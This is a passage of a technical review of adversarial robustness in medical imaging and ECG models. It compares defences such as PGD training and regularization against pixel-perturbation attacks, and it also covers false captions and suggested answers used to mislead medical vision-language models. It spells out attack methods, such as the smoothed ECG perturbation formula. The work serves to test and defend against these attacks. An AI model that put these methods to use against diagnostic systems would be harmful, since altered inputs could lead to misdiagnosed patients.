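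MART may seem the most robust method on the eye photographs only because it gives the same answer to most images. Its two-class accuracy falls only from 55.0% on clean images to 49.2% at 8/255 and is close to the share of the most common class, as would be expected from a model that did this. Sensitivity and specificity would show whether MART did.

TRADES and HAT generally kept more clean accuracy than PGD training and MART but lost more under strong attacks. Dong and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because they search for altered images in different ways, but their results on other networks cast doubt on this. With the larger Wide-ResNet-28-10, HAT had the highest accuracy on the four eye grades under AutoAttack at 8/255 (43.9%) and MART had the lowest (40.3%). HAT also had the highest accuracy with MobileNetV2, a network small enough for phones (27.5%). It is hard to see why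 HAT would reach 27.5% with this smaller network but only 1.7% with ResNet-18, unless the ResNet-18 run had unsuitable settings or went wrong.

Network size affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. All four defended Wide-ResNets scored between 56.6% and 61.2% on clean images across the four grades, well above the constant classifier. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 they scored between 40.3% and 43.9%, and even the best was slightly below the constant classifier. The defended MobileNetV2 models scored 40.8% to 46.1% on clean images and 24.2% to 27.5% under attack. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which the wider network lost less clean accuracy.

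Xu and colleagues designed multi-perturbations adversarial training for diagnostic models, and Dong and colleagues also tested it. On the two-class eye task, it scored 42.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1% for plain PGD training. The test set had 240 images, so the difference is one or two photographs.

### Chest X-rays and organ outlines

Dong and colleagues trained models on 8,000 chest X-rays and attacked the models with PGD. They measured AUC over 14 possible findings. A classifier that gives every image the same output has an AUC of 0.5.

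| Test budget | Ordinary training | PGD training at 4/255 | PGD training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.714 |
| 1/255 | 0.233 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| 2/255 | 0.157 | 0.602 | 0.626 |
| 4/255 | 0.140 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| 8/255 | 0.117 | 0.304 | 0.355 |

Adversarial training did not reduce performance on clean images here, and the smaller training budget improved it. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to the similarity of chest X-rays, which all show the same anatomy against much the same background. They think small alterations therefore act like extra training images and help the model generalize. An AUC of 0.71 leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a stronger model might gain less.

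The defended models ranked patients usefully at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. At 4/255 they did little better than chance, and at 8/255 they ranked sick patients below healthy ones more often than not, even when they had been trained at that budget. Attacks stronger than PGD could worsen all of these results.

Models that outline structures were much more robust. Dong and colleagues applied PGD training to U-Net, a standard network for this task, and used attacks that directly targeted the Dice score.

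| Task | Training | Clean Dice | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Ordinary | 0.883 | 0.243 | 0.140 |
| | PGD | 0.867 | 0.803 | 0.694 |
| Lungs on X-ray | Ordinary | 0.988 | 0.391 | 0.246 |
| | PGD | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.860 |

The defended lung model lost less than one hundredth of its Dice score on clean images and kept most of its accuracy under perturbations of 8/255. One likely reason is that the edge of a lung is large and high-contrast, so a change of eight brightness levels cannot erase it, though the same change could erase a faint sign of early disease.

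Like a constant classifier, a model that ignored the image and always drew the same average pair of lungs would score well above zero under any attack, because lungs occupy roughly the same part of every chest X-ray. Such a fixed outline probably couldn't come close to a clean Dice of 0.981, which suggests that the defended model still follows each patient's anatomy. It is less clear how much of the score at 8/255 comes from the image, and a comparison with a fixed outline would have been useful.

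### Five architectures on skin lesions

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, December 2025) compared five network designs on 3,297 skin-lesion photographs, 1,800 benign and 1,497 malignant, with 660 held back for testing. All five undefended networks had clean accuracies of at least 85%, and a stronger starting model should make the robustness gain easier to interpret.

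ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 are established image networks, and MobileNetV2 is the phone-sized network from the survey. The fifth design, ConvNeXt, is a newer convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, such as a larger field of view in each layer. The researchers trained each design once in the ordinary way and once with ten-step PGD at a budget of 2/255. They then tested the models at 4/255, twice the training budget.

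Their strongest attack combined Square Attack with APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. They call this combination AutoAttack, but the full AutoAttack set includes two more attacks, so accuracy against the full set could be lower than they report. All accuracies are in percent.

| Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Clean AUC | FGSM | PGD | Strongest attack |
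|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 87.73 | 0.964 | 61.67 | 15.15 | 12.73 |
| | PGD | 82.27 | 0.920 | 81.21 | 78.64 | 73.79 |
| DenseNet121 | Ordinary | 89.55 | 0.958 | 47.88 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| | PGD | 70.15 | 0.673 | 85.61 | 64.70 | 46.97 |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 88.94 | 0.967 | 65.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| | PGD | 60.15 | 0.452 | 82.73 | 66.21 | 27.88 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ordinary | 88.03 | 0.954 | 56.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
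| | PGD | 46.52 | 0.393 | 80.76 | 46.06 | 7.42 |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 85.15 | 0.938 | 55.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| | PGD | 70.15 | 0.889 | 66.36 | 19.85 | 0.15 |

ConvNeXt's result is the best in any of these classification tests. PGD training raised its accuracy under the strongest attack from 12.73% to 73.79% and lowered its clean accuracy by about five and a half points. Benign lesions make up 54.6% of the collection, so a model that called everything benign would score about 54.6% under any attack if the test set has the same mix. ConvNeXt beats that baseline by about 19 points, but the other four defended networks fall below it, including DenseNet121, whose accuracy under attack rose from 0.30% to 46.97%.

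Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's design makes it easier to defend and that networks built for efficiency are inherently fragile. Their table gives reason to doubt the comparison, because some of the attacks failed, raising accuracy instead of lowering it. After PGD training, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 were all far more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. ResNet50's accuracy rose from 60.15% on clean images to 82.73% under FGSM and 66.21% under PGD.

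The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues showed the same warning sign. The defended ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B2 had AUCs of 0.452 and 0.393 on unaltered lesions, which is worse than chance, whereas the same designs reached 0.967 and 0.954 with ordinary training. These clean AUCs also suggest that something went wrong, because a normal trade-off between clean and robust accuracy would not reverse the ranking of patients.

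Batch normalization may explain part of this. A network that uses it and trains only on altered images stores averages that may not suit clean ones. ResNet50, DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B2 and MobileNetV2 all use batch normalization. ConvNeXt uses layer normalization, which relies on each image's own values and stores no averages, so its apparent advantage might come partly from its normalization. Recomputing the stored averages on clean images and repeating the tests would check this and take little computation. MobileNetV2 fits this explanation less well, since its accuracy stayed higher on clean images than under FGSM.

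The loss of clean performance also looks more serious when converted into patients. The study reports an F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of malignant lesions the model finds, FP the number of benign lesions it calls malignant and FN the number of malignant lesions it misses. The defended DenseNet121 made 197 errors on the 660 clean images and had an F1 of 0.5321, which means it found 112 malignant lesions. The undefended version found 260. If the test set has the same proportion of malignant lesions as the whole collection, it contains about 300, and sensitivity fell from about 87% to 37%. The same calculation gives a fall from 90% to 25% for ResNet50, but only from 93% to 87% for ConvNeXt. The calculation assumes that the researchers computed F1 for the malignant class, as their labels imply.

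The defended EfficientNet-B2 called too many lesions malignant, about 550 of the 660. MobileNetV2 lost sensitivity on clean images, but it still ranked lesions fairly well (clean AUC 0.889), so a lower threshold for calling a lesion malignant would recover much of that sensitivity.

With 660 test images, ConvNeXt's 73.79% has a sampling error of about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. The 27-point gap between ConvNeXt and DenseNet121 is far larger, but the researchers trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. They acknowledge this and recommend repeated runs.

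The survey also contradicts the claim that MobileNetV2 cannot be defended. Dong and colleagues' PGD-trained MobileNetV2 scored 23.2% on multiclass skin-lesion classification under full AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255. The version in the newer study classified only one image in 660 correctly at 4/255. One obvious difference is that the survey's model was trained at 8/255 and the newer one at 2/255.

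### Keeping diagnostic accuracy

Han and colleagues reported more favourable results for clean performance. They trained ResNet-50 networks on chest X-rays, knee MRI and CT images of lung tumours, with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3/255. The table shows the clean AUC for their network with separate normalization layers and for an ordinarily trained one.

| Finding | Ordinary | Adversarial, separate layers |
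|---|---|---|
| CT: malignant tumour | 0.952 | 0.955 |
| Knee MRI: healthy ligament | 0.824 | 0.825 |
| Knee MRI: partial injury | 0.742 | 0.741 |
| Knee MRI: complete rupture | 0.921 | 0.918 |
| X-ray: enlarged heart | 0.798 | 0.853 |
| X-ray: fluid in the lungs | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| X-ray: consolidation | 0.918 | 0.936 |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| X-ray: partly collapsed lung tissue | 0.808 | 0.818 |
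| X-ray: pneumothorax | 0.865 | 0.791 |
| X-ray: fluid around the lungs | 0.912 | 0.931 |

Ordinary and adversarial training give almost identical results on CT and MRI, and their average AUCs across the seven chest X-ray findings are 0.871 and 0.864. Some individual findings changed more. For pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.791 and sensitivity from 71% to 57%, while specificity rose from 80% to nearly 100%. A pneumothorax can be an emergency, so a hospital might not accept more missed cases in return for fewer false alarms.

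Han and colleagues report no significant differences, but their test on the chest X-rays was very unlikely to detect any, because it used only 202 scans and a significance threshold of p < 0.001. Their statistics for pneumothorax are also hard to reconcile, because the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap but the p-value is 0.330. The result on 22,433 X-rays from another institution is stronger evidence. On those scans, the network with separate layers again performed nearly as well as the ordinarily trained one, while adversarial training with shared layers did worse.

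Clean performance also changed little as the training budget varied from 0.001 to 0.04, even though a budget of 0.04 allows changes of about ten brightness levels. These AUCs were measured using the network's separate layers for clean images, which makes the result less surprising than it would be if clean and adversarial images shared the same layers.

### What radiologists thought of the saliency maps

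Adversarial training also affected the models' saliency maps, even when no one was attacking the model. A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly the loss responds to a change in it, which roughly shows which parts of the image influence the model. Han and colleagues asked six radiologists with five to eight years of experience to rate maps for 100 images from each dataset, on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (clearly pointing to the disease).

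| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial, shared layers | Adversarial, separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Maps from the ordinary network looked much like random noise. A network that relies on many weak features responds slightly to pixels all over the image. Adversarial training removes weight from those features, as in the linear example in the previous section, so the response probably concentrates on stronger ones, such as the outline of the heart or the border of a tumour.

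All six radiologists gave the network with separate layers the highest average score for every type of image. They agreed less about adversarial training with shared layers, and one rated its MRI maps below those of the ordinary network. Even the best maps averaged only between 2 (a doubtful match) and 3 (a definite but partial match) on the rating scale. The ratings measure whether a map points to the right place, and a separate trial would be needed to test whether the maps help radiologists diagnose more accurately.

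### Adapting the budget to each image

Li and colleagues tried to preserve clean accuracy by adjusting the perturbation budget for each image, as the previous section describes. They tested the method on images of melanoma, benign keratosis and ordinary moles from HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. The test set has 299 images of each, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%. This balance makes accuracy easier to interpret than in the other skin studies.

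Six networks were trained with seven-step PGD and an L2 budget of 0.3. The table gives averages, in percent, for three larger networks (ResNet34, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121) and three small ones (MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and SqueezeNet). "Mixed" training gives clean and altered images equal weight. The "adaptive margin" method changes each image's budget in much the same way as increasing-margin training.

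| Training | Larger: clean | Larger: 20-step PGD | Small: clean | Small: 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.81 | 12.00 | 70.77 | 12.56 |
| Plain PGD | 70.41 | 63.14 | 67.83 | 61.35 |
| Mixed | 71.66 | 60.19 | 68.72 | 58.23 |
| Adaptive margin | 71.45 | 61.58 | 68.01 | 60.42 |
| Perturbation-adaptive | 71.93 | 65.46 | 69.48 | 63.81 |

All four kinds of adversarial training gave accuracies far above the constant classifier's, with and without an attack. The perturbation-adaptive method had the best accuracy in every column, but it beat plain PGD training by only about two points, so most of the robustness comes from adversarial training of any kind. With 897 test images, the sampling error for a single network is about three points either way, but the gain was consistent across both groups of networks, so a small real improvement is plausible.

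The method combines the adaptive budget with an extra loss term that penalizes differences between the outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image. Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately on ResNet34 and MobileNetV2. The adaptive budget alone raised clean accuracy and gave about the same robustness as plain PGD training. The extra term alone gave even higher clean accuracy but less robustness, and combining the two gave the most robustness.

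The attacks were probably mild. An L2 budget of 0.3 spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image would change each value by only a fifth of one brightness level. The undefended networks kept about 12% accuracy under PGD, whereas those in the tests at 4/255 usually fell to nearly zero. Iterated FGSM, which takes repeated steps using the sign of the gradient, was more damaging. It reduced accuracy to 54.00% for the larger networks trained with the adaptive method and to 54.84% for the small ones. Nobody has reported AutoAttack results for these models, so the figures are not comparable with the survey's.

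### Vision-language models

Newer medical systems use vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and respond in words. An attacker can manipulate the text as well as the image's pixels. These models have billions of weights, far more than the classifiers above, so developers usually adapt an existing model to medicine and add adversarial training at that stage.

In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model with four billion weights. They used about 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight kinds of medical image, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and microscopy, and kept 17,662 pairs for testing. One version of the model answers directly. The other writes out its reasoning first and had a second round of training that rewarded good reasoning.

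| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Before medical training | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Ordinary medical training, direct answers | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Ordinary medical training, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarial training, direct answers | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarial training, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by nearly 60 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than three. No classifier in the survey came close to gaining that much for so small a loss. This may not show that large models are easier to defend, because the attack may have been weak. The paper does not state the test budget, and PGD was the only attack. Under the same attack, the original model kept 59.50% accuracy with no defence, and the models with ordinary medical training stayed around 25%, the rate expected from guessing among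 four options. A strong attack that aims for wrong answers should push accuracy well below that rate, as it did with the eye and skin classifiers.

Another explanation for the original model's 59.50% is that medical fine-tuning made the model more fragile. Fine-tuning could teach it to rely on weak features like those in Tsipras and colleagues' theory. Running the attack at several budgets would help separate the two explanations, since a strong attack should lower the original model's score too as the budget grows.

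The training attack is also hard to compare with the others. The paper describes the attack as changing the image, but according to its list of settings, PGD changed the input embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the model converts its input into. The limit of 0.01 on those changes does not correspond to any particular number of brightness levels.

Pramana and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the model more robust, because the version that reasons scored two points higher under attack than the direct version. With 17,662 test questions, that difference is more than sampling error. But the reasoning version also had a second round of training, which was adversarial, and the direct version did not, so the extra adversarial training could explain the difference. Of the two versions trained without adversarial training, the one that reasons did slightly worse under attack.

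The paper also proposes randomized smoothing, in which the model classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and the most common answer is used. This can certify robustness to small L2 changes, but the paper reports no certified accuracy, so its evidence for robustness comes from the PGD test.

### Does robustness carry over to other kinds of image?

Guasch-Martí, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Aloe-Vision*, tested whether training a model on altered images from one kind of scan also protects it on other kinds, which would save much work. They gave medical vision-language models of 7 billion and 72 billion weights an extra round of training on 17,200 misleading examples made only from bone X-rays. The test set covered several other medical datasets, including X-rays, MRI and ultrasound.

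These attacks put a false caption on the image or in the question, suggested an answer, or attached a legend that did not match the image. Unlike the attacks in the rest of the report, they are visible to a person and have no perturbation budget. The training also did not use PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the extra training.

| Question and attack | Guessing | 7B before | 7B after | 72B before | 72B after |
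|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no attack | 41.7 | 59.6 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 66.6 |
| False caption on image | 41.7 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 3.5 | 16.2 |
| False caption in question | 41.7 | 15.0 | 43.8 | 8.2 | 51.0 |
| Suggested answer | 41.7 | 41.6 | 50.2 | 75.0 | 63.5 |
| Image region, no attack | 25.0 | 69.1 | 76.9 | 72.5 | 82.0 |
| False caption on image | 25.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
| False caption in question | 25.0 | 10.3 | 58.5 | 2.9 | 57.0 |
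| Suggested region or label | 25.0 | 26.3 | 68.6 | 19.7 | 54.3 |
| Mismatched legend | 25.0 | 34.4 | 58.0 | 9.4 | 33.1 |

The training helped in every case except that the larger model became worse at resisting suggested answers about whole images. It helped most with questions about a particular region, where every score after training was above guessing. When the image carried a false caption, both models still did far worse than guessing on whole-image questions after training, because they usually repeated the caption.

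Guasch-Martí and colleagues conclude that the robustness transfers reliably to other specialties and image types. The pooled scores only partly support this, since some of the improvement may come from the X-rays in the test set. Accuracy without an attack also rose by up to 9.5 points, which suggests that the models learned something about the questions themselves from the extra round of training.

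A model could also do well by learning that the added text is always wrong. Ruling out one option makes a multiple-choice question easier, which may be why the larger model originally scored 75.0% with a suggested answer and 63.0% without one. Adding true captions to the test would show whether the trained models check the text against the image or always reject it.

Robustness to false captions transfers between scan types more easily than robustness to small pixel changes. To resist false captions, a model has to learn to trust the image over the text, whether the image is a bone X-ray or an ultrasound scan. The pixel features that an attacker can exploit probably differ between the two. A model could therefore learn to ignore false captions on every kind of scan and still be vulnerable to pixel attacks such as PGD on all of them.

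The closest test with pixel changes used only chest X-rays. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, on chest X-rays from one collection. They then attacked it with 20-step PGD on three collections it had not trained on. Under attack, the best of three training methods had an AUC of 0.694 on CheXpert, 0.541 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.505 on PadChest, which covers 192 findings, many of them rare. The PadChest result is about the same as giving every patient the same score.

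## Measured robustness gains on ECG and other physiological signals

In several tests on ECGs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 43% or less to between 60% and 80%, with little loss of clean accuracy. Most of the eye and skin classifiers did no better under attack than a model that gives every patient the same answer, but the defended ECG models did far better than that. However, they may resist only the kind of change they trained on. Some models trained on PGD examples did worse than undefended ones when the attacker used smooth changes that resemble natural variation in a heartbeat.

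### How an ECG differs from a photograph

Each ECG lead is a single series of voltages over time, and each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes. There is a small P wave as the upper chambers contract, then a tall, narrow QRS complex as the lower chambers contract, then a rounded T wave as they recover. Cardiologists know these shapes well enough to notice a small change that no heart would produce, whereas a change of a few brightness levels in a photograph is easy to miss because neighbouring pixels often differ by that much.

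ECG noise also comes in known frequency bands. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) place tremor at 3–12 Hz, muscle activity at 12–50 Hz and 100–150 Hz, and electrode movement at 50–100 Hz. A filter that blocks everything above 50 Hz removes much of this noise but not the tremor, which overlaps in frequency with the heartbeat. Low-frequency adversarial changes can also pass through this filter.

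Many heart conditions are rare, which makes plain accuracy especially misleading. In the study by Yang and colleagues, only 2.7% of the test recordings came from patients with a moderately or severely weakened left ventricle. Researchers therefore often balance the classes in the test set or report an F1 score averaged over the classes. Another option is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), where precision is the share of positive results that are correct. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC about equal to the share who have the disease, which is 0.027 in the Yang study.

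### Smoothed perturbations

PGD moves every reading up or down by a full step because it uses only the sign of the gradient. After several steps, many readings have shifted as far up or down as the attack allows, with sudden jumps between neighboring readings. On an ECG, this looks like a small square wave laid over the heartbeat.

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019), Han, Hu and colleagues (not the Han and colleagues who trained the X-ray networks) asked two heart and medicine specialists to compare 100 pairs of original and PGD-altered traces. The specialists picked out the altered trace 95% of the time, even though the budget was only 10 microvolts. Comparing two traces side by side is easier than spotting a single altered ECG in a clinic, but the result still undermines the idea that a small budget makes a change invisible.

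The team then designed smooth adversarial perturbations (SAP). The attacker adjusts a list of changes, θ, and adds a smoothed version of it to the ECG:

x′ = x + (1/5) · (θ ∗ K₁ + θ ∗ K₂ + … + θ ∗ K₅)

Each K is a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value in θ with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. The five kernels are 5 to 19 readings wide. If θ alternates between +10 and −10 microvolts at every reading, the narrowest kernel reduces the change to about 0.2 microvolts, because the ups and downs cancel. If θ stays at +10 for a long stretch, the change in the middle of that stretch remains +10. The attack runs PGD on θ with the smoothing included in the calculation, so it searches for the most damaging smooth change. This works better than making a jagged change and smoothing it afterwards, which could remove the part that fooled the model.

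Han and colleagues tested SAP on a 13-layer network that sorted single-lead recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The data came from a 2017 public competition with 8,528 recordings. The attack used 20 steps of PGD followed by 40 steps on θ, and it changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. The specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 still belonged to the same class. They could tell a smoothed example from its original only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

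Adding random noise to the altered ECGs and smoothing them again still produced an adversarial example for 87.6% of the recordings the attack had succeeded on. Someone altering an ECG this way would therefore not need to control every reading exactly.

Every smoothed change also fits within the ordinary L∞ budget, because an average of values between −ε and +ε stays in that range. A model that resisted every change within the budget would therefore resist smoothed changes too. PGD training does not guarantee this, since the training attack may produce only jagged changes, leaving the model untrained on smooth ones. Han and colleagues similarly warn that adversarial training protects only against the attacks it includes.

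### Plain PGD training on 12-lead ECGs

Ma and Liang (2020), in *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, tested PGD training on CPSC2018, a public set of 6,877 recordings with nine labels, including normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and several kinds of blocked conduction. Most recordings last between 6 and 60 seconds. Ma and Liang divided each lead by its largest absolute value, so a perturbation budget of 0.01 allows changes of up to 1% of that value. They considered larger changes visible. The test set has 50 recordings of each class, so a classifier that always predicts the same class has an accuracy of 11.1%.

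Standard adversarial training did not converge well on these recordings, as the same researchers explained in a follow-up, Ma and Liang (2021), *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. They solved this by training on clean recordings alone for the first ten epochs (passes through the data). They then added examples from 20-step PGD and raised the budget steadily until the last epoch:

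εₜ = ε · (t − 10) / (70 − 10)

With a final budget of 0.01, the attack uses 0.005 at epoch 40, so the network can learn to tell the rhythms apart before it is trained on the full attack. The table shows accuracy in percent under a 100-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.56 | 63.33 | 8.89 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| PGD at 0.005 | 83.78 | 82.44 | 71.56 | 50.22 | 1.33 |
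| PGD at 0.01 | 82.67 | 82.00 | 75.56 | 63.56 | 6.89 |
| PGD at 0.05 | 73.11 | 69.78 | 61.78 | 57.33 | 39.56 |
| PGD at 0.1 | 62.89 | 59.33 | 52.89 | 50.67 | 42.89 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 0.44% to 63.56%, almost six times the constant classifier's score. Clean accuracy also rose by about three points. Ma and Liang take this as a sign that robustness and accuracy need not conflict, but the gain is 14 of 450 recordings and could be due to chance. Training with larger budgets lowered clean accuracy, by 17 points at a budget of 0.1.

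In the 2021 paper, Ma and Liang also trained on MIT-BIH, a much older public collection of 109,446 single heartbeats from 47 people, sorted into five classes. Here they could use a perturbation budget of 0.1, ten times as large as before. A convolutional network trained with ten-step PGD at that budget was 64.74% accurate under 100-step PGD at the same budget, while the undefended version scored 0.00%. Clean accuracy fell from 93.83% to 91.17%. Ma and Liang repeated the rarer heartbeats until all five classes were the same size, so a classifier that always predicts the same class scores 20%, and a fifth of the result can depend on a small number of distinct heartbeats.

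Ma and Liang attribute the difference between the two datasets to the labels. Cardiologists labelled MIT-BIH beat by beat, which gave 87,554 training examples, whereas CPSC2018 has one label per recording, which gave 5,905. Input length probably matters too, because an attacker who can change more values can do the same damage with a much smaller change to each. A CPSC2018 input has 8 leads of 33,792 readings each, or 270,336 values, compared with 187 for a single MIT-BIH heartbeat. The MIT-BIH budget is hard to defend as a model of a hidden attack, because Ma and Liang describe heartbeats altered by 0.1 as hardly recognizable.

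### Where PGD misses smooth changes

The 2021 paper includes a test of the same models against SAP with 100 steps. The table compares results under the two attacks, in percent. The "small network" is an eight-layer network without convolutions.

| Data and network | Training | Test budget | PGD | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH, small network | Ordinary | 0.01 | 69.74 | 82.56 |
| | PGD at 0.1 | 0.01 | 81.04 | 75.88 |
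| | PGD at 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.07 | 24.47 |
| CPSC2018, convolutional | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.44 | 55.33 |
| | PGD at 0.01 | 0.01 | 63.56 | 70.22 |
| | PGD at 0.05 | 0.01 | 57.33 | 34.22 |
| | PGD at 0.1 | 0.01 | 50.67 | 32.89 |

SAP did less damage than PGD to the undefended networks but more to several of the PGD-trained ones, so Ma and Liang's conclusion that SAP is the weaker attack does not hold for every network. PGD may use any smooth change that SAP may use, so it must have missed the worst change in those cases. The small network's accuracy at a budget of 0.1 is therefore at most 24.47%, and the PGD figure of 57.07% overstates its robustness by more than 30 points.

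Two of the defended CPSC2018 models were also about 21 and 22 points less accurate under SAP than the undefended one. Their lower clean accuracy explains only part of this. The most likely reason is that they had learned to resist the jagged patterns PGD produces, much as Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had learned to resist only FGSM. The step size may also have contributed. Ma and Liang's default is 0.01, so at a test budget of 0.01 each step could be as large as the whole budget.

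The failure is avoidable. The CPSC2018 model trained at 0.01 kept 70.22% under SAP, and the convolutional MIT-BIH network trained at 0.1 kept 73.80% at that budget. Both did better under SAP than under PGD, as a soundly defended model should. A developer who tested only with PGD would have missed the failure in the other models.

### Noise-to-signal regularization

A developer can also try to make a model robust without generating adversarial examples by adding a loss term that penalizes sensitivity to the input. Ma and Liang (2020) proposed two such losses in *Improve Robustness of DNN for ECG Signal Classification* and reported that the better one beat adversarial training.

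The method starts from the fact that networks built from common layers behave like a linear model in a small region around each input. In that region, the score for the correct class is w·x + b, where w and b depend on x. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. For an L∞ budget ε, the shift can be no larger than ε‖w‖₁, so the noise-to-signal ratio is at most:

R = ε‖w‖₁ / |w·x + b|

The loss includes β · log(1 + R) for each correctly classified ECG, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier two-number example, weights (1, 4) gave a score of 1.3, so a budget of 0.3 gives R = 0.3 × 5 / 1.3 = 1.15. Because R is above 1, the attacker can change the sign of the score. With weights (1, 0), R = 0.3 × 1 / 0.9 = 0.33, so the attacker cannot change it. In a real network, this holds only while δ is small enough to keep the input in the same linear region.

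The table shows the convolutional network's accuracy on MIT-BIH, in percent, at a budget of 0.1. Jacobian regularization is an older method that penalizes how strongly all the outputs respond to the input. SPSA is an attack that tries many small random changes to the input and estimates a direction from the resulting outputs, without using the model's gradients.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | SPSA |
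|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94 | 0 | 0 |
| Jacobian regularization | 87 | 54 | 52 |
| Noise-to-signal regularization | 93 | 71 | 58 |
| PGD at 0.1 | 91 | 65 | 66 |

Noise-to-signal regularization scores six points higher than the PGD-trained network under PGD but eight points lower under SPSA. SPSA takes so much computation that Ma and Liang ran it on only 810 heartbeats, and the two columns therefore use different samples. But this difference is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the PGD-trained network scored almost the same in both tests. When a gradient-free attack lowers a network's score by 13 points more than PGD does, gradient masking is the first explanation to suspect. Ma and Liang instead cite the SPSA result as evidence against masking, apparently because their method did well against SPSA across all budgets combined.

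The PGD-trained networks used for comparison may also have been weaker than necessary. Ma and Liang also trained networks at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, using ten PGD steps. If they used the default step size of 0.01, ten steps would cover only 0.1, so the attack could hardly explore those larger budgets. Both networks did badly under the 100-step attack.

Chance may also account for some of the method's lead. In the 2021 paper, the convolutional network's validation accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 73.65% with β = 0.3, 53.03% with β = 0.4 and 71.77% with β = 0.7. These swings of about 20 points look more like variation between training runs than a smooth trade-off, and they are much larger than the gap between the two methods. On CPSC2018, Ma and Liang chose β with a validation set of just 45 recordings. The chosen model scored 67.33% on the test set at a budget of 0.01, compared with 63.56%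 for PGD training, a difference of 17 recordings. Showing which method is better would require repeated runs.

Noise-to-signal regularization had a clearer advantage under SAP. At a perturbation budget of 0.01 on CPSC2018, it kept 82.22%, twelve points more than the best PGD-trained model. Training on smoothed examples is therefore the more relevant comparison.

### Training on smoothed examples

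Shao, Fu and colleagues made this comparison on the 2017 competition data in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022). They used an equal mix of clean recordings and SAP examples to train the same 13-layer design that Han and colleagues had attacked.

They also proposed a method that combines this with distillation. Distillation usually trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, but here both networks are the same size. The first network trains on clean and smoothed adversarial recordings with the usual labels. The second trains on both kinds of recording too, but with the first network's output probabilities as labels. For example, an ECG that is mostly normal but looks a little like atrial fibrillation might be labeled "80% normal, 15% fibrillation, 5% other". Such labels help keep the second network from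 becoming overconfident.

The training attack used five PGD steps and five smoothing steps, while the test attack used 20 and 40. The researchers built each attack against the defended model itself. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, in percent.

| Training | SAP | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.56 | 39.06 |
| Jacobian regularization | 42.23 | 38.05 |
| Distillation alone | 50.79 | 45.77 |
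| Noise-to-signal regularization | 73.39 | 71.02 |
| Adversarial training with SAP | 80.40 | 78.55 |
| Adversarial training with distillation | 82.70 | 81.15 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled accuracy under both attacks. It also beat noise-to-signal regularization under both, contrary to Ma and Liang's results. One reason may be that Shao and colleagues did not tune the regularizers' settings for this dataset, which could favour adversarial training.

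Models trained on smoothed changes also resisted jagged ones here, losing only about two points. This is less surprising given that SAP starts from a PGD example and the two attacks used similar, very small budgets. Distillation added another two to three points. This gain was larger than the variation between runs, but distillation requires training two networks.

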